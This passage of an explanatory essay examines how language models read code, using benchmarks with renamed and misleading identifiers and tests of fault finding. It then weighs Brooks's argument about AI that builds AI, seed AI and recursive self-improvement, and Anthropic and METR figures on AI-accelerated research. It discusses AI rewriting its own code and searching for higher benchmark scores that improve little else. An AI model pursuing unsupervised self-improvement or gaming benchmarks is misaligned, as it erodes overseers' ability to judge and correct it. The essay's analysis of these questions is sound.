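| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.6 | 78.4 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5 | 78.2 | 86.2 | 66.4 |

These aren't percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared with students' exam marks for explaining code. But losing the names hardly worsened the models' summaries of the contest functions. The original names were short, typically about two letters, and the reader had to rely on the algorithm anyway.

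The classes typically had names of about eight letters, and replacing these names hurt performance much more. GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper when the code used names like `MinesweeperGame` and `sweep`. After the researchers replaced the names, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Weaker students also tend to describe code line by line when they can't see its purpose.

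Still, not all of this drop is a failure of understanding. If a function multiplies its input by 1.2, the name `add_sales_tax` gives the reader information that isn't in the calculation. Without the name, nobody could know whether the function adds tax or converts one unit into another. Minesweeper is different because its rules are visible in the code, and somebody who knew the game might recognise them.

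A name briefly states what something is for, so another way to test a model is to have it restore missing names. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) did this with Java code from 51 projects, using models from the Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek families. The best overall rate of exact matches was 16.4%, which understates the models' ability because sensible alternatives counted as wrong. In one example, Qwen correctly restored the name `isReadable` but wrote `logger` where the original had `log`.

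### When the names are wrong

Misleading names are a harder test than missing ones. Suppose somebody names the reversing function `sort_descending` and tries it on 1, 2, 3. It returns 3, 2, 1, as a descending sort would. The name is shown to be wrong only by a list that isn't already in ascending order, such as 2, 3, 1, for which the function returns 1, 3, 2 instead of 3, 2, 1.

Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the names in a piece of code with names from an unrelated piece. Models then chose between two descriptions, one of the code itself and one of the code that had supplied the names. Guessing would score 50%.

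| Model | Original names | Placeholders such as `var0` | Names from other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did almost as well without meaningful names, so they could evidently identify the right description from the rest of the code. Yet false names still led them to the wrong one about a quarter of the time. Changing the prompts and training smaller models further did not remove the problem. All four models in the table date from 2024, and companies have since replaced that generation.

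Names mattered much less for a narrower question. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify a variable's type, such as number or text, when the nearby code was enough to determine it. Removing the variable's name or replacing it with a false one changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points.

Output prediction shouldn't depend on names either, since renaming changes nothing that the program computes. Le, Pham and colleagues tested this on 96 fairly complicated contest programs, asking for step-by-step reasoning. These are the percentages of correct outputs:

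| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Near-identical strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 75.5 |

Every model did worst with names that look almost alike. That isn't good evidence that the models rely on what names mean, because such names are hard for anyone to tell apart. GPT-4o's score fell by less than one point with misleading names but by seven with placeholders, which is odd if it was relying on the names' meaning.

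Memory may explain part of the drop. When the researchers changed the inputs, GPT-4o still gave the output for the old ones on 13 programs with their original names but only two with misleading names, so familiar names apparently helped it recall answers it had seen before. DeepSeek V3 never made this mistake on the contest programs.

### Students and reasoning models

People also rely on names when they read code. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers found errors faster when names were descriptive and initially misinterpreted code that contained misleading clues.

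The experiment with 50 undergraduates allows a direct comparison. Besides the original functions, they predicted the outputs of versions with meaningless or misleading names. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen gave the same versions to small models, of which these two reasoning models did best:

| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced students | 34% | 27% | 26% |
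| Intermediate students | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| Most experienced students | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek reasoning model (7B) | 64% | 64% | 52% |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 45% | 44% | 34% |

Both models coped with meaningless names but lost 11 or 12 points when the names were misleading. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss was in JavaScript, where its score fell by 20 points, compared with about five in Python. Reasoning therefore didn't stop misleading names from lowering these models' scores, although they still did better than the beginners in every column.

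The most experienced students did best with misleading names. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that these students read the structure of the code and ignored the names, but the result may well be due to chance. The published percentages imply that the 56% is 15 right answers out of 27, and that the beginners' drop from 34% to 26% is a difference of three answers.

The experiment probably also understates how much names help people. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), even the original versions used the function name `myFunct`, so that students couldn't guess the answer from it. Across all students, meaningless variable names lowered scores by only 1.8 percentage points and misleading names by 2.4. Replacing `reverse` with `sort_descending` might lower scores more.

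Larger reasoning models can reason at greater length about misleading code, but this doesn't always help. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) altered 1,279 output-prediction questions. The alterations include renamed variables, false comments and wrong hints about the output, according to *TREAT* (2025), which reuses the benchmark. In *CodeCrash*, reasoning models used two to three times as many tokens on the altered questions and sometimes failed badly. After one kind of false hint, QwQ-32B produced more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens.

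Models also take shortcuts in their written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 10.7% of reasoning traces for renamed code relied on surface clues, compared with 6.3% for the original code. Adjusting the model to give more weight to the relevant statements reduced the rate to 2.7%, so the weakness may be partly correctable.

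In the spring of 2026, Guzmán Lorenzo tested Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent model in these naming experiments (*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, 2026). In readable code, the model noticed and corrected wrong names. When asked to restore scrambled code, it usually kept the wrong names, often beside a comment that correctly described what the code did. It seems to have kept them to stay close to the source, which is arguably what restoring code means, rather than because it misunderstood the code. The experiment can't settle how far newer models have overcome the problem, because one person designed and scored it, it covered only two programs, and the tests on readable code were single runs.

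### Purpose and faults

As PROUST's developers argued, whether code has a fault depends on what it is meant to do. Here is a version of the loop from the end-of-semester Java exam, in Python:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    m = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > m:
            m = n
    return m
```

The function returns 3 for [3, 1, 2], which is right, but 0 for [−5, −2], which isn't in the list. If it is supposed to find the largest number in any list, this is a fault. If the numbers are daily rainfall in millimetres, they can't be negative, and the function works. A name like `rainfall` would help a careful reader decide whether the function needs fixing.

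So fair tests of fault finding tell the model what the program should do. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) took 1,307 Python and Java programs with descriptions and planted one simple fault in each test version, such as a loop that stops one step early. They asked ten models for the number of the faulty line. When a model answered correctly, they made changes that did not affect the program's behaviour, such as renaming variables, adding false comments or inserting code that never runs, and asked again.

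In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. It found a planted fault in a loop that checks a diagonal. The researchers then renamed the main function to `howManyQueens` and the board to `final_result`, and added a misleading comment. This time Claude identified a harmless line in another function as the fault.

Across all the tests, models missed 78% of the faults they had found before. Code that never runs was especially damaging, reducing average accuracy to about 20%. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini scored only one or two percentage points higher than older ones.

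The 78% probably overstates how much the changes affected the models. A model that finds a fault by luck once may well miss it the next time, even in identical code. Asking for a line number also adds a difficulty that has little to do with understanding. GPT-4 often miscounted lines in beginners' programs, and inserted code adds more lines to count. Miscounting would also help explain why 56% of the correctly located faults were in the first quarter of a program and only 6% in the last. Miscounting can't explain the chessboard example, where Claude attributed the fault to a different piece of code.

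These programs are also much longer than Brooks's page. Haroon and colleagues excluded programs under 50 lines, and their 750,013 test versions contain 245 million lines, or about 330 each. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the same models would find a fault in the six-line loop or in a one-page program.

Planted faults also do not closely resemble beginners' mistakes. Each of these programs had one fault in otherwise competent code. Beginners' programs usually contain several faults, as PROUST's developers found, and one can hide the effects of another.

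### False alarms on correct code

Haroon and colleagues' test can't measure false alarms, because the model is told in the prompt that the program is faulty. In practice, a reviewer doesn't know whether a program is faulty. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty, and a reviewer catches all 10 but also rejects 20% of the 90 correct ones. Then 18 of the reviewer's 28 rejections, or nearly two-thirds, are false alarms.

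Another of Shen and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring this. They showed models a piece of code with a description and asked whether the two matched. Rejecting the right description amounts to claiming that correct code doesn't do what it should. This is how often the models did so:

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43% | 65% | 85% |
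| Llama 3 70B | 12% | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19% | 29% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 41% | 61% |

When the code kept its original names, none of the models accepted a wrong description, but the wrong descriptions came from unrelated code and were easy to reject. Some of the correct descriptions may have been unclear, since programmers had written them as documentation and the code often depended on functions that the model couldn't see. Even so, the models accepted the same correct descriptions much less often when only the names in the code changed.

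These models from 2024 too often reported a mismatch between code and its description, while the students who read Code Llama's functions tended to assume that faulty code matched its description.

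## What program comprehension implies for AI that builds AI

Brooks compared AI programs with a beginning computer science student to reach a conclusion about AI research. Even if the comparison was right in 2017, the conclusion also depends on an assumption about what it takes to improve an AI system.

### The inference in three steps

Brooks left this assumption unstated in 2017 but spelled it out a year later, right after his reading of the TextEdit function. With it added, the argument goes like this:

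1. A system that improves itself by rewriting its code must understand that code.
2. No AI system understands even one page of code as well as a beginning student.
3. So AI systems that write better AI systems than people do are a long way off.

The first premise concerns a system's own code because the people Brooks was criticising imagined that AI would improve itself by rewriting that code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, coined the term "seed AI" for such a system. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach human level or beyond after many rounds of rewriting.

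A system with minimal intelligence can't understand much of its own code. So either the early rounds of improvement need little understanding, which Brooks's first premise rules out, or the initial system has to be fairly capable.

Language models don't fit this picture well. Much of what makes one model better than another is in its parameters, which nobody wrote and nobody can read like a program. A model that helps build its successor works on training code, data and experiments, and doesn't need to edit itself. It still has to work with a lot of code, so a weaker version of the premise could hold for it.

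The step to the conclusion has another weakness. Brooks's "a long way" describes a distance in ability, and we can infer little about time from it unless we know how fast the systems are improving. The best language models went from frequent mistakes on beginners' questions to almost none within a few years, so a large shortfall in ability in 2017 was compatible with a fairly short wait.

### Improving a program without understanding it

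A program can repair another program without understanding it. Suppose the comparison in the six-line program is wrong and we want the program to print the smallest number. Python has six basic comparison operators, so a search program can try each one, run the result and keep the versions that print 1:

| Comparison | Prints for [3, 1, 2] | Prints for [3, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| `n < m` | 1 | 1 |
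| `n <= m` | 1 | 1 |
| `n > m` | 3 | 3 |
| `n >= m` | 3 | 3 |
| `n == m` | 3 | 3 |
| `n != m` | 2 | 1 |

With the first list, the search keeps two versions, and both are correct for every list. The search doesn't require any understanding of what a loop or a smallest number is.

Training can also improve a language model without anyone understanding the result, since nobody has to know what each parameter does.

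In 2018, Brooks objected to headlines about learning software that writes learning software. In the system he discussed, a fixed procedure written by people built a neural network, and another network learned to adjust the settings for its size, connections and number of layers. Brooks pointed out that the software did not write any code. But it helped design an AI system without being able to read code, so not every contribution to AI requires that ability.

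Defenders of the first premise can reply that blind search soon becomes too slow. If a program has ten comparisons and each could use any of the six operators, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. Testing them all takes about 17 hours if each test takes a thousandth of a second, but about 6,900 years if each test means training a small model for an hour, unless many computers share the work. A reader who can see that only one comparison is suspicious needs at most six tests.

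The number of tests the search needs also depends on what each test reports. If a test gives only a pass or a fail, the search may have to go through most of the combinations. If it reports how many of the ten operators are right, the search can change one operator at a time and needs at most 50 further tests. Real measures of progress are usually more informative than a pass or fail but less informative than this count.

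The measure of success also has to be sound. With the list [3, 2, 1], the search would also keep `n != m`, which always prints the last number in the list. A person who understands the program would reject that version, or at least try another list. The problem is harder for AI systems, because there is no agreed set of right answers that shows whether a new version is more intelligent. *Levels of AI self improvement* lists measuring intelligence and testing new versions among the intrinsic difficulties of recursive self-improvement. It argues that many small optimisations combined with learning could still produce a mild form of superintelligence.

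Developers mostly measure their progress with benchmarks. A search for higher scores may find changes that improve little else, much as `n != m` passed the weak test. Brooks's objection to exams applies here too, since somebody has to judge whether a higher score reflects greater competence.

### Running the code instead of predicting it

A coding agent falls between blind search and reading. It is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands, so it can open and edit files, run the program and read the output. It chooses a change based on what it understands of the code, then uses the result to choose the next one.

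Being able to run code removes much of the need to predict outputs. Models often failed to predict the result of a loop with 1,000 passes, but an agent can run such a loop in a fraction of a second. The agent still has to decide what to run and work out what the result means.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test of this ability, which the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

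Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that real training runs would not speed up as much. But both models could measure how fast the code ran after each change, so feedback alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 3 and 52. Mythos Preview must have proposed better changes or tried many more of them. Better proposals would suggest that understanding code still helps when an agent can run it.

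Feedback works best when tests are quick and failures are obvious. In another of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it normally takes two or three days.

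Being able to run code doesn't guarantee an answer. Two colleagues received Brooks's list reversal program with the names removed. One ran it and could only guess what it did, while the other traced it and found the answer.

Feedback is much less useful when each experiment is slow. Training a leading model can take months and cost a lot, so a team can't try thousands of variants at full size. Researchers usually test ideas on smaller models first and hope the results hold for larger ones.

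They don't always carry over, as an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows. Agents based on Claude worked on the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they managed to close:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and roughly $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

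Weak tests are a problem in ordinary software too, because faulty code can pass them. At Anthropic, Claude now reviews every proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic checked past changes and found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers and their checks at the time had missed those bugs, so reading code can reveal faults that running it has not. The figure doesn't account for false alarms, which models from 2024 often raised about correct code.

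### From reading a page to building AI

Brooks's argument does not support the converse inference, that a system that reads short programs well can build better AI. If understanding a page of code is necessary for that work, a system that understands one may still face many other obstacles.

In 2018 Brooks gave a reason to expect more obstacles, describing AI systems as having many millions of lines of code, usually written in several languages by many people. A million lines would fill 20,000 pages of 50 lines each. Someone who understands each page separately may still not know how a change on one page affects the others.

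However, probably no single engineer understands a whole system of this size either. Engineers rely on names, comments, tests and colleagues, and they change one part at a time. If the first premise required understanding all the code fully, it would imply that people can't improve AI systems either.

There is little experimental evidence on whether getting better at reading programs makes models better at building software. In Meta's experiment, training on execution traces greatly improved models at predicting program outputs but made almost no difference to repairing real software. The other evidence is that models have improved at both over the same years, but many other things about them also changed, so the trend can't show that one ability produced the other.

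Research is a harder test than repairing software. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may judge other answers to their own questions strictly. But the agents could clearly write and run the code, so their work fell short for some other reason.

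### How much of the work Claude does

Most of the published figures on AI's part in AI research come from Anthropic. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automating AI research, observe that some people see the growing use of AI at leading companies as evidence that full automation is on the way. The figures measure quite different things:

| Measure | Result | Basis |
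|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | more than 80% | attributed lines of code |
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | lines of code |
| Researchers' output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | about 4 times as much | median estimate of 130 staff |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76% | ratings by Claude |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | ratings by Anthropic's models |

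Merged code is code that has become part of the company's shared code base. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't always tell whether Claude wrote a line, and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. But the share of lines doesn't show who decided what to write. Anthropic also says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

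Anthropic also thinks the true gain in researchers' output was somewhat lower than their estimate of 4 times. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share at this level was below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

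Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Those models might judge another Claude model's contribution too generously, or might miss human decisions that nobody wrote down. The rise from below 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss easily, but it measures who carried out the tasks, not how much better the resulting AI systems were.

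### Whether AI has made progress faster

METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to internal data, including results for unreleased models. They published their findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

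The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

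Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that the index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. If progress is now twice as fast, AI's share of the increase alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. That is not far from what Anthropic said in September in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, where it found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

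People disagree about how alarming this is. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But a rate estimated from one year of data, with this much uncertainty, is a weak basis for extrapolation.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would with an ordinary scientific paper.

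Even the lower estimates are a problem for how Brooks framed the question. He asked when AI systems would be better than people at writing AI systems, but an assistant that is worse than its human colleagues at the hardest parts of the work can still make the whole team faster. In its earlier review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

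### Choosing questions, judging results and paying for experiments

Anthropic says the part of AI research that people still do best is deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It tested one aspect of this using 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models were given the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which had been given the outcome of the session, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion as better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

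These moments favour the models because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Neither set is a random sample of research decisions, so the results can't show who would choose better in an ordinary session. They suggest that the models were improving but often failed to match a good researcher's choice.

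Anthropic replies that such judgement may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that models may lack good judgement for a while and then acquire it. Both replies are plausible, but the agents whose results the original authors rejected were also good at engineering, and that did not make up for whatever they lacked.

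People's time is another limit. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study by Anthropic in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Human code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude now writes code faster than people can check it. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the company's hiring managers have begun to stress autonomy and judgement over specific technical expertise.

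Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes the effect of such bottlenecks. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast, the whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast, and no speedup of that half alone can make the whole twice as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, overall progress might be only about twice as fast.

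Computing power, or compute, limits how many experiments a company can run and how large they can be. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration, but experiments and agents still need compute. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and it says its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic expects that if AI took over all of the research, compute and how efficiently the systems use it would determine the pace.

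These limits won't necessarily stop progress soon. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.
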